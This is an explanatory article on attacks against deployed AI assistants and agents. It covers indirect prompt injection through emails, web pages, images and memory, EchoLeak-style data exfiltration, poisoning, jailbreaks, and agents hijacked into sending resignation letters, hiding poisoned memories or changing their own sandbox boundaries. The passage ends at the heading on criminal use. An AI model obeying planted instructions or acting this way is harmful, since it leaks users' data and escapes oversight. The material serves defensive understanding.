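# Security vulnerabilities of deployed AI systems and the case for strict protection

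## What is a security vulnerability in an AI system?

A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system work against the people who own it or rely on it. AI systems share the vulnerabilities of all software, such as stolen passwords and programming errors. They also have some of their own, because the model at the centre of the system learned its behaviour from data instead of having it written line by line by a programmer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes older cases from image recognition in which small changes to a picture led models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Language models, which read and write text, brought further weaknesses. These matter more when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over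 several steps with tools such as a browser, email or a code runner, because a hijacked agent may send money as well as give bad answers.

### The parts of a deployed assistant

An assistant that can read and reply to a person's email might be asked to summarise the unread messages and answer any urgent ones. The language model that does this is stored as a very large file of numbers learned in training, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement.

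On its own, the model has no access to an inbox and no memory of earlier sessions. Ordinary software gathers what it needs into the context, which is all the text and images the model processes to produce its next output. The context usually begins with the system prompt, the developer's instructions on what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The user's request follows. The software may add notes saved from earlier sessions, which serve as the assistant's memory, and documents retrieved for the task, in this case the unread emails and perhaps an attached contract.

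The model then produces text. Some of it goes to the user, and some takes the form of a tool call, an output that ordinary software carries out as an action, such as sending an email. To send the email, the software needs credentials, here a digital key to the user's mailbox, so the mail server treats the message as the user's own. The result of the action goes back into the context, the model produces its next output, and the loop continues until the task is done.

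### Who attacks, and what they want

Security engineers classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what it should, on data nobody has tampered with) or availability (the system works when people need it). The email assistant can fail on any of them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical loss of confidentiality, in which a malicious email gets an agent to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. OpenAI also demonstrated a loss of integrity on its own product, a browser with a built-in agent. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on availability, in which attackers plant text instructing a model to do some slow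 task before it answers, or not to use its search tool.

NIST's taxonomy has nearly the same headings, with privacy in place of confidentiality, and adds misuse, where the attacker wants help that the system's owner has restricted. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to give help it is meant to refuse.

What attackers can do depends on which part of the system they can reach. A user can attempt a jailbreak or coax out the developer's instructions just by typing. With enough queries, a user can also attempt distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A third party with no account may still be able to write an email, web page or shared document that the assistant will later read, and can use it to attempt indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a model makes it follow the attacker's instructions.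 It is indirect when the text sits in content the model reads for a user, who is then often the victim.

Suppliers provide training data, ready-made models and add-on tools, and a dishonest or compromised supplier can attack anyone who uses their products, directly or indirectly. One method is data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. Insiders at the developer or the operator already have legitimate access to weights, logs or keys. A state can work from any of these positions, with more money and patience than most attackers, and may want the weights for itself.

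An attacker's knowledge of a model matters as well as their access to it. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can study it for as long as they like, and Vassilev and colleagues note that some attacks developed on openly available models also work on closed ones.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Much of computer security consists of keeping commands separate from the data they work on. The textbook example of failure is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type something that the database treats as another command, and may obtain the whole database. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database interprets the command before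 it fills in the blank, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

A language model has no such blank. It receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a likely next token from that sequence. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all go through the same calculation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, David C writes that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". The post gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. The recruiter intends each CV to be treated as data, but a candidate can hide a line in it telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply.

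Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and outside text. Microsoft (2025) describes a technique called Spotlighting, in which software puts markers around outside text or between its words, or re-encodes it, and developers use the system prompt to tell the model not to obey anything in that text. This lowers the risk, but the markers and the system prompt are part of the same stream of text, and the model follows them only because of a tendency learned in training. According to David C, such measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

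NIST's Vassilev and colleagues had compared prompt injection to SQL injection a few months earlier, calling the missing separation between instructions and data "a similar flaw". David C calls the comparison dangerous, though he also traces prompt injection to instructions and data sharing a channel, and both sources say that current defences do not fully protect against it. The comparison fails on the remedy, because SQL injection can be prevented with parameterised queries and nobody has an equivalent for today's models. A web developer who has heard the comparison may go looking for one.

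David C proposes a different analogy, the confused deputy. In computer security, this is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the system's designer should assume that it will sometimes take orders from the wrong person and consider what could happen as a result. In the worst case, the email assistant does whatever a stranger could do with direct access to its tools. David C suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for the task if the organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

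David C says prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, and OpenAI considers it unlikely ever to be fully "solved", much like scams aimed at people. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, still described the problem as unsolved in June 2026. These judgements are about models as developers now build them. None of the three proves that a model with separate channels is impossible, and Fogel's advice is explicitly for the period until models and the software that runs them can enforce firm divisions of privilege. SQL injection is a discouraging precedent. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches.

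### Attacks, mistakes and misuse

Suppose an AI assistant sends a confidential contract to a company that should not have it. If an email planted by an attacker caused this, it is a security failure. If the assistant confused two clients with similar names, it is an error, which Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy because no adversary is involved. If the user wanted to leak the contract and asked the assistant to help, it is misuse, because the assistant did what its user wanted and harmed someone else.

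In practice, security vulnerabilities can be hard to separate from ordinary errors. OWASP has a category called excessive agency, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) summarises as damaging actions that follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs". The cause is too much access or autonomy, and the damage can be the same whether an attacker or a mistake triggered it. Removing an assistant's ability to delete messages therefore prevents it from deleting them by accident as well as under an attacker's influence. False statements are also hard to classify. The model may have invented an error in a summary, or someone may have tampered with the source, and the reader usually cannot tell which from the summary.

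Jailbreaks are a borderline case between security vulnerabilities and misuse, because the user attacks the developer's restrictions, often to harm somebody outside the conversation. NIST's taxonomy counts them as attacks. OpenAI (2026) has a programme that pays outsiders who report safety problems. It covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent, provided that the hijack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, although the company runs occasional private programmes for certain harms, such as biological risks. The success threshold is a condition for payment and a poor measure of danger, because an email that hijacked one assistant in ten would not qualify even though its sender could mail it to thousands of people.

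Microsoft also requires an injection to have a security impact before counting it as a vulnerability. Text is included in the context because it may influence the output, so influence alone is not enough. An injected message that leaks the user's data or triggers an action the user never intended meets this test, while one that only changes the tone of a summary does not.

### Probabilistic safeguards and hard limits

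A probabilistic safeguard is training or a filter that makes attacks succeed less often without ruling them out. One example is Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or not, and a probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The usual measure of a probabilistic safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker achieves their aim. One drawback is false positives, the harmless requests or actions that the safeguard blocks, and a stricter filter generally produces more of them as it stops more attacks.

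An attack success rate also depends on who is attacking. A filter may do well against a fixed list of known attacks but much worse against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack based on how the system responds. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, though they note that this is often difficult and slow.

A hard limit is a rule that ordinary software or hardware outside the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. Microsoft adopted one after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a hijacked assistant could leak a user's data through an image link in its answer, which the user's browser would load without a click. Microsoft closed that route in the surrounding software, so it stays closed even when a prompt injection has taken over the model. The guarantee covers only that route, so Microsoft had to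 take similar steps against certain untrusted links. Microsoft prefers such guarantees where it can get them, but regards detecting prompt injection with certainty as an open research problem.

Many hard limits apply the old rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. An assistant that only summarises email does not need a key that can send it. Microsoft's guidance on defending agents also advises developers to remove a privilege after each use. The agent must also be unable to change the limit itself. Poireault reports Fogel's account of cases in which an agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it.

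Strict protection means either a hard limit or a safeguard set to reduce successful attacks even if the system becomes less useful. In Microsoft's Outlook, for example, the Copilot assistant can draft a message, but the user must approve and send it. Microsoft considers this very effective but concedes that it is less convenient. The inconvenience would be considerable for someone who wanted the assistant to handle their inbox overnight.

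### Where weaknesses become public

Developers publish much of the evidence about their own systems. A system card describes a new model's abilities and the tests it went through, which may include attacks. A risk report assesses how dangerous the model is given the safeguards around it. Companies also publish engineering posts, such as OpenAI's account of the resignation letter. Developers can draw on access that outsiders lack for all of these, but they also choose what to test and what to publish.

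Ordinary software has a more uniform system, in which a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record gives a public number to a flaw in a particular product so that everyone who uses the product can find and fix it. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic became one of the organisations that may assign these numbers, according to Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). The system fits AI awkwardly. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that CVEs suit software components and that models fall outside their scope, except possibly a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned, since its altered weights are a distinct object that people can track. Minutes of the CVE Board mention a draft playbook on when to assign numbers to flaws in AI systems, and record the view that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

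Prompt injection has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of flaw. A search of CVE records, which cover individual cases, may therefore find the email program that loaded a dangerous image but miss the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email.

Two wider catalogues organise what researchers know. The NIST taxonomy, last issued in March 2025, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. ATLAS, which the US research organisation MITRE maintains, lists the attacker's aims at each stage, the techniques that serve them, and case studies, following the format of MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 16 aims, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. ATLAS changes faster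 than the NIST document. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that it has moved to monthly releases, expanded its coverage of agents, and added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. Some of its case studies describe tests rather than crimes. In one from 2020, Microsoft's own testers copied an internal model by querying it, then used what they learned to make the original approve requests it should have refused.

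## Which weaknesses do developers rank highest, and on what evidence?

NIST's taxonomy and MITRE's ATLAS classify attacks without ranking them, but OWASP does publish a ranking. Since 2023 it has listed the ten most serious risks in applications that use large language models (LLMs), and security teams use the list as a checklist when testing products, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP (2026) released the third edition, the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, in early August. The meanings in the table mostly follow SC Media's summary, produced in partnership with OWASP, and an independent reading by Eric (2026), *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*.

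| Rank in 2026 | Risk | Meaning | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals personal, confidential or secret data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, and does damage with them | 6 |
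| 4 | Supply chain | Flawed or malicious models, data or software come in from outside suppliers | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone plants harmful material in the data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Missing limits let someone run up costs, exhaust the service or copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False but credible output misleads a person or another program | 9 |
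| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders learn instructions or tool descriptions that the developer meant to hide | 7 (as system prompt leakage) |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in document search let attackers plant or extract text | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

The ninth entry concerns embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage and let software find passages related to a question.

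Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's account of the OWASP list, quotes the project's leaders: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Eric reviewed the defences OWASP recommends and found that for six of the ten entries they rely on restricting access, checking permissions outside the model, or checking output before anything uses it. The exceptions are supply chain, poisoning, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

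### How OWASP made the ranking

Hundreds of practitioners vote on which risks matter most for OWASP's list, and until 2026 it rested on their judgement alone. For the new edition, the project also gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Using classifiers it built, the project found 6,639 records with enough detail to sort by type of risk. These figures come from Steve Wilson, the list's founder, as reported by the software security company ReversingLabs. Invicti gives the same figures, but OWASP's own announcement mentions only "thousands" of incidents.

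The vote makes up three quarters of the ranking and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is built by consensus, and they did not want one noisy year of data to override it. They consider a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differ widely.

A weighted average of ranks would not produce the published order, however. Prompt injection came first in the vote and below tenth in the incident data, so its score would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Sensitive information disclosure, which Invicti says ranked the same in the vote and the data, would score about 2 and take first place. OWASP may have combined points instead of ranks, in which case a large enough lead in the vote could outweigh a low place in the data. Or the leaders may have kept prompt injection first by judgement. Invicti's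 account suggests they did, since it gives OWASP's explanation for the low incident count as the main reason the entry stayed first, but ReversingLabs reports that the three-to-one weighting determined every place.

The voters' occupations may also have affected the result. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems...* that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. Security companies also sponsor the project, as OWASP (2026) announced in a September press release. Nothing suggests that sponsors influenced the ranking. But people whose job is to stop attackers may well rank attacks above failures that involve no attacker, which is how Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* interprets the vote.

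### What moved, and why

OWASP kept all ten categories and reordered eight of them. Some entries moved only because others did. Three rose, improper output handling fell five places, and the other four fell one place each.

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places. Mend.io attributes this to the voters, who can now see the cost of wasted computing on an invoice. Misinformation rose two places because of the incident data, despite the vote. Excessive agency rose three places, which both the vote and the data supported. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that it rose because of how organisations now use models. Most early LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools, while by 2026 agents with memory and access to files had become the norm.

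Improper output handling fell furthest in the ranking, even though OWASP broadened the category. It now includes programs that automatically load links in a model's output, which is how Microsoft's assistant could leak data through an image. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who runs another OWASP project, calls the fall "a relative move on a crowded list". Rises are relative too, so an entry can move up while the danger it describes stays the same.

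Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the prominence of excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs wide powers to find and repair its own security gaps, so limiting those powers makes it less secure. His objection applies more to the usual remedy than to the ranking, since an agent that can repair itself can also do a lot of damage when someone hijacks it.

### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

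Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten if OWASP had ranked weaknesses by raw incident counts. This is surprising, especially because OWASP defines prompt injection broadly enough to include input from ordinary users as well as attackers.

OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls a defense effect: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." The security company Citadelo accepts this and adds that exploitation of live systems is becoming rarer. They may be right, but by this reasoning prompt injection would keep first place whether the count was high or low.

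The explanation also has to account for data leaks, which organisations work hard to prevent too, but which appear in the incident data about as often as the voters expected. OWASP would need to show that defences work better against injection than against leaks, or that fewer injections come to light. Wilson says attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them, which makes the first possibility harder to believe. Defences could still be reducing injection incidents if the software around the models blocks most injections.

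Part of the gap may come from how the classifiers sorted the records. Eric describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten entries in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle, and final impacts at the centre. A single attack can involve several entries. The theft of a customer file might start with an email containing injected instructions, pass through an agent with too much access, and end as sensitive information disclosure. Whoever reports the theft will know about the file but may never find the email.

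The databases also have gaps. A vulnerability record describes a flaw in a product, which may have harmed thousands of people or been reported by a researcher before anyone exploited it. Companies rarely have a reason to publish flaws in assistants they built for internal use. Victims may not notice an injection, because a hijacked agent acts with the user's own credentials. Databases of AI harms usually depend on press reports and volunteers, which favours failures that anyone can see, such as a chatbot's false statement. That would make misinformation look more common relative to less visible attacks.

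New European rules should improve the records for products, though perhaps not the public records. According to Constantin, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to warn a national response team within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The act covers products and not how customers deploy agents, so it will miss many failures caused by customers' own settings.

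OWASP could test its explanation by rereading a sample of the records it filed under data leaks and excessive agency and counting how many began with an injection. Operators could publish the number of attempts their defences block. If defences explain the low count, there should be many attempts and few successes, and organisations with weak defences should suffer more injections per deployed system than those with strong ones. If attackers have preferred other methods, there should be few attempts at all. Without such evidence, the low count is weak evidence that the danger is either high or low, and prompt injection ranks first because of practitioners' judgement.

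### Unbounded consumption

An application has this weakness when it does not adequately limit how much computing its users can trigger. An attacker can then make the service unavailable, run up a bill the operator cannot afford, or send enough queries to copy the model. Running up the bill is nicknamed "denial of wallet", after denial of service, the older practice of flooding a website until it stops responding.

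The 2026 edition emphasises that an attack can cost the operator far more than the attacker. In a passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP writes that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". They can do this with specially written requests, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that agents make this worse because one request may start a long stretch of reasoning, repeated model calls, queries to outside services and new cloud jobs, and the agent may retry any step that fails. Cohen says a single request can turn into "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes".

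The traditional defence, a cap on requests per minute, works badly here because it counts a one-line question the same as a request that sets off two hundred operations. OWASP therefore recommends limits on computing use and spending, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when its consumption looks abnormal. Cohen would add budgets for each user and session, timeouts, and caps on an agent's steps and tool calls. Ordinary software can enforce all of these as hard limits, and they work equally well against an agent stuck in a loop with no attacker involved.

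A cap will sometimes cut off a long task that a user legitimately wanted. A single spending cap for the whole service also lets an attacker shut it down for everyone by using up the budget. Separate budgets for each user reduce this problem, as long as the attacker cannot easily open many accounts.

### Is misinformation a security matter?

OWASP's entry covers output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading but credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. Causes include hallucinations (statements the model made up), ambiguous requests and biased data.

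The 2025 edition mostly treated this as a problem of users trusting fluent text too much. In 2026 OWASP treats it as a failure of the whole system, because other programs now act on what models produce. In an example from Invicti, a developer asks an assistant to look for faults in some code. The assistant invents a critical vulnerability and files a report, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. An agent with permission to change live systems could do more damage. Eric notes that even a model with no tools can do harm if it invents a passage in a summary and somebody believes it.

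Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap for any item. Mend.io, which sells software for checking AI-written code, concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The data do not support this because they count incidents without measuring their cost, so a false sentence and a stolen database may each count as one incident.

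Most misinformation falls outside NIST's definition of security because no one is attacking the system. The distinction matters in practice because a check that catches 99 in 100 mistakes may be good enough when the mistakes don't adapt to it, but an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Counting the two together also makes the comparison with prompt injection less meaningful, since everyday errors happen without an attacker.

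Still, the two problems share some remedies. OWASP recommends basing output on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them, which would also catch some of the false statements that attackers plant. Misinformation therefore makes sense on a list of risks for developers to manage, though it becomes a security vulnerability only when an attacker can deliberately cause the error.

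### The separate list for agents

OWASP (2025) published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed over more than a year, and the review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. OWASP's announcement highlights three threats: hijacking of an agent's behaviour, misuse of its tools, and abuse of its identity and privileges.

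The 2026 LLM list covers models used as components inside an application. The agentic list covers models that call tools, keep memory between sessions, and affect other systems. Contributors and supporters mention threats that hardly arise for a model that answers one question at a time, such as corrupted memory and failures that spread between agents. CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the two lists as a pair, one for systems that generate content and the other for systems that take action.

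The two lists overlap a good deal in practice. Hijacking an agent's behaviour is often just prompt injection, and misuse of tools and privileges covers much of the same ground as excessive agency. OWASP acknowledges this by referring to the agentic list in its entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption. Both lists apply to an assistant that reads and sends email. Mend.io suggests instead sorting systems by what they can do, asking whether each component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to.

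The agentic list also came out eight months before OWASP first weighed votes against incidents. OWASP's announcement mentions real incidents but gives no count, and one supporter, Tal Skverer of Astrix Security, wrote that agents in live use were still at an early stage. The later incident data support the list's general concern, because excessive agency is one of the entries where the data match the practitioners' vote.

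## How can text that an agent reads take control of it?

Prompt injection, first on OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications, can reach an agent through the content it reads for its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions to forward the past month of internal messages. The user then asks an agent to summarise the inbox. If the attack works, the agent sends the messages to the attacker as though the user had asked for that too.

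### How the attack unfolds

The attacker first has to place text where an agent will read it, which for an inbox takes only an email address. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who does not know which model the agent runs on, when it will open the message or what the user will have asked it to do. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and hijack the agents that summarise them, although in practice some models resist much better than others.

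The text then enters the agent's context, usually because the user made an ordinary request. Some agents also check the inbox on a schedule, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may need no input from the user. Either way, the software puts the stranger's words into the same sequence as the user's request and the developer's instructions.

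The attack then succeeds if the model follows the email as an instruction instead of treating it as material to summarise. A model cannot ignore every instruction outside the user's message, because someone who asks an agent to install a program from its manual wants it to follow the manual. The model therefore has to work out which instructions the user would endorse, and the attacker writes the email to sway that judgement. OpenAI advises users against broad requests, such as telling an agent to take whatever action their emails need, because it finds that wide latitude makes it easier for hostile text to influence the agent. Models also vary from one run to the next, so an email that fails once may work on a second reading.

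Nothing has happened outside the model up to this point. If the model follows the instructions in the email, it produces a tool call, and ordinary software uses the user's credentials to forward the messages.

In the inbox example, the tool call also sends the data out. In other attacks, the agent collects the data with one tool, and the data leaves through another channel the system permits, such as a request to a website or an image loaded from one. An attacker who only wants to delete files or send a false message does not need to get data out.

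### Three conditions for stealing data

Simon Willison, a software developer, has collected dozens of these attacks on his blog. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), he writes that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

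Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. An agent that browses the web without access to private data has nothing worth leaking. An agent that reads only files from trusted colleagues should never receive the hostile text, and one that cannot send data out may be hijacked without revealing anything. An assistant that can read and send email meets all three conditions with a single account.

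The conditions are harder to check when users assemble an agent from several products. Willison's warning was mainly about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A vendor can close the leaks in its own product but cannot control what a user connects to it.

These connections also change after the user has approved them. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports that 931 of them changed within six weeks and that vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that could. An agent that met two of Willison's conditions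 might therefore come to meet the third without its user doing anything.

Willison's test is about data theft, so an agent can pass it and still do serious harm. An agent with a payment tool and a web browser can lose its user's money without access to any private documents. Anthropic says that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. That description is also too narrow for harms other than data theft, which can result from hostile text and one consequential tool.

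### Where the hostile text can be

Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022, naming it after SQL injection. At the time, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on test applications built for the paper and on deployed products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. Willison's 2025 article lists 14 cases of data theft by prompt injection disclosed between April 2023 and February 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. Researchers reported most of these cases, and the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left the product. Willison complains that many developers still confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking and dismiss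 it as an embarrassment for the model's maker.

Web pages were among the first places where researchers planted instructions. Greshake and colleagues found that text on a page could steer Bing Chat in the browser's sidebar even when the text was invisible to human visitors. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) that a page's contributors, as well as its owner, can embed instructions in it, so even a trustworthy site may be unsafe. OpenAI also lists email attachments, calendar invitations, forums and social media posts as possible sources of planted instructions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that instructions could also reach a programming assistant through code that a programmer imports from a public collection.

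The instructions can also be in a picture. Greshake and colleagues built an example in 2023, when models that accept images were new. The problem has become more important with agents that operate a computer through screenshots, because a hostile message on the screen reaches the model as part of an image. Anthropic's tests of browser agents include attacks in images as well as in page text.

Attackers can also plant a document in a collection that an assistant searches for answers. The document may stay there for months until somebody asks a question that retrieves it, and that person need not have opened it or know that it exists.

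### False memories

An attack can outlast the session in which it arrives if the agent has long-term memory. In personal agents such as OpenClaw, the model decides what to note about the user's preferences and affairs. In later sessions, a note planted by an attacker looks like something the user told the agent. According to a blog post from Princeton University, an attacker can poison such a memory once and exploit it repeatedly.

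Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting one hostile email among harmless ones on a real mail server. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, its reply did not reveal this to the user, and the memory changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. Attacks succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases with OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are high for such a demanding test, but the emails came from a model that the researchers had trained specifically to write them, and stronger models than the two tested are now available. The researchers also assumed that users do not routinely inspect what their agents have stored, which is probably true of most people.

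Memory also complicates Willison's test. An agent may read a stranger's email in one session and handle private files in another, and neither session alone meets all three conditions. If the sessions share a memory, hostile text in the email can reach the second session, so a developer has to apply the test to the whole system.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the company Aim Security discovered that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the researchers' demonstration. An attacker emailed an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Its answer contained confidential details in a form that made the employee's own program send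 them to the attacker when it displayed the answer. The employee did not have to click on anything. The flaw put at risk the emails and files that Copilot could read on the employee's behalf.

Copilot had no tool for sending email in this setting, but it met Willison's third condition because of how other software displayed its answers. A developer who looked only at Copilot's tools might have missed this.

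Microsoft already had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed links from answers, and a browser rule that restricted where images could load from. The researchers got past all three. The browser rule was a hard limit and worked as configured, but it protected less than it appeared to because it allowed connections to a Microsoft service that could forward requests to other sites.

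Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Security announced its findings. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to act, SecurityWeek reports. Its severity score was 9.3 out of 10, but 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's material in certain contexts, though this also excludes some relevant information.

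EchoLeak differed from earlier prompt injection attacks in that the victim did not have to click. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a production system, but Willison's list contains many earlier ones. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was "real-world" in that the product was real, but Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

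Researchers soon demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with Gmail connected. An email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an outside website. The request came from the agent's servers instead of the user's browser. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. There is no public evidence of victims here either.

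### The resignation email

In OpenAI's test of its Atlas browser, the agent resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the out-of-office reply the user wanted. The attack leaked no confidential data, but it misused the user's authority to send messages, which any useful email agent needs to some degree.

OpenAI found the attack with a model it had trained to search for injections. This automated attacker could see the browser agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders, so a criminal might have had more trouble finding the same attack. OpenAI retrained the agent's model against the attacks it had discovered, strengthened the surrounding safeguards, and had released the new model to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025.

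Zenity Labs describes how the updated agent detected the injection and did not resign when OpenAI repeated the test. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the attack it knew about, but weak evidence that the agent resists attacks OpenAI had not found. Tech Digest reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

### The disclosures of July 2026

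The Next Web describes four pieces of security research published within about ten days in July 2026. Only one, which appears to be Zhang and colleagues' work on false memories, involves an attack through text that an agent reads. The Next Web says that in a trial with an inbox connected through Google's sign-in, the hostile emails got past normal spam filters, and the agent saved the attacker's instructions in more than half of cases without warning the user. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack still worked against several kinds of defence. The Next Web suggests remedies such as recording where each memory came from and asking the user before saving one, but mentions no fix by any vendor.

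Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, by faking a user's click. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this exposed the user's Gmail, calendar and most recent Google document. In May, Anthropic had limited other extensions to a fixed set of tasks, which stopped them from giving Claude arbitrary instructions. Manifold found on 7 July that they could still start those tasks in the current version. By default, the user has to approve a task before it runs. TechRadar gives the flaw a severity score of 7.7 with this default and 9.6 if the user has allowed Claude to act without asking.

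The other two projects were less closely related to prompt injection. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep cheaply poisoned a downloadable model so that it wrote insecure code. PromptArmor measured how quickly connectors change, which is a source of risk, but did not break into anything, despite The Next Web's headline.

The Next Web concludes that the model behaves properly in all four cases and that the failure is in the system around it. That fairly describes the faked clicks, but not the false memories, where the model followed a stranger's instructions, or the poisoned model, where the fault was in the weights.

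### What criminals have done

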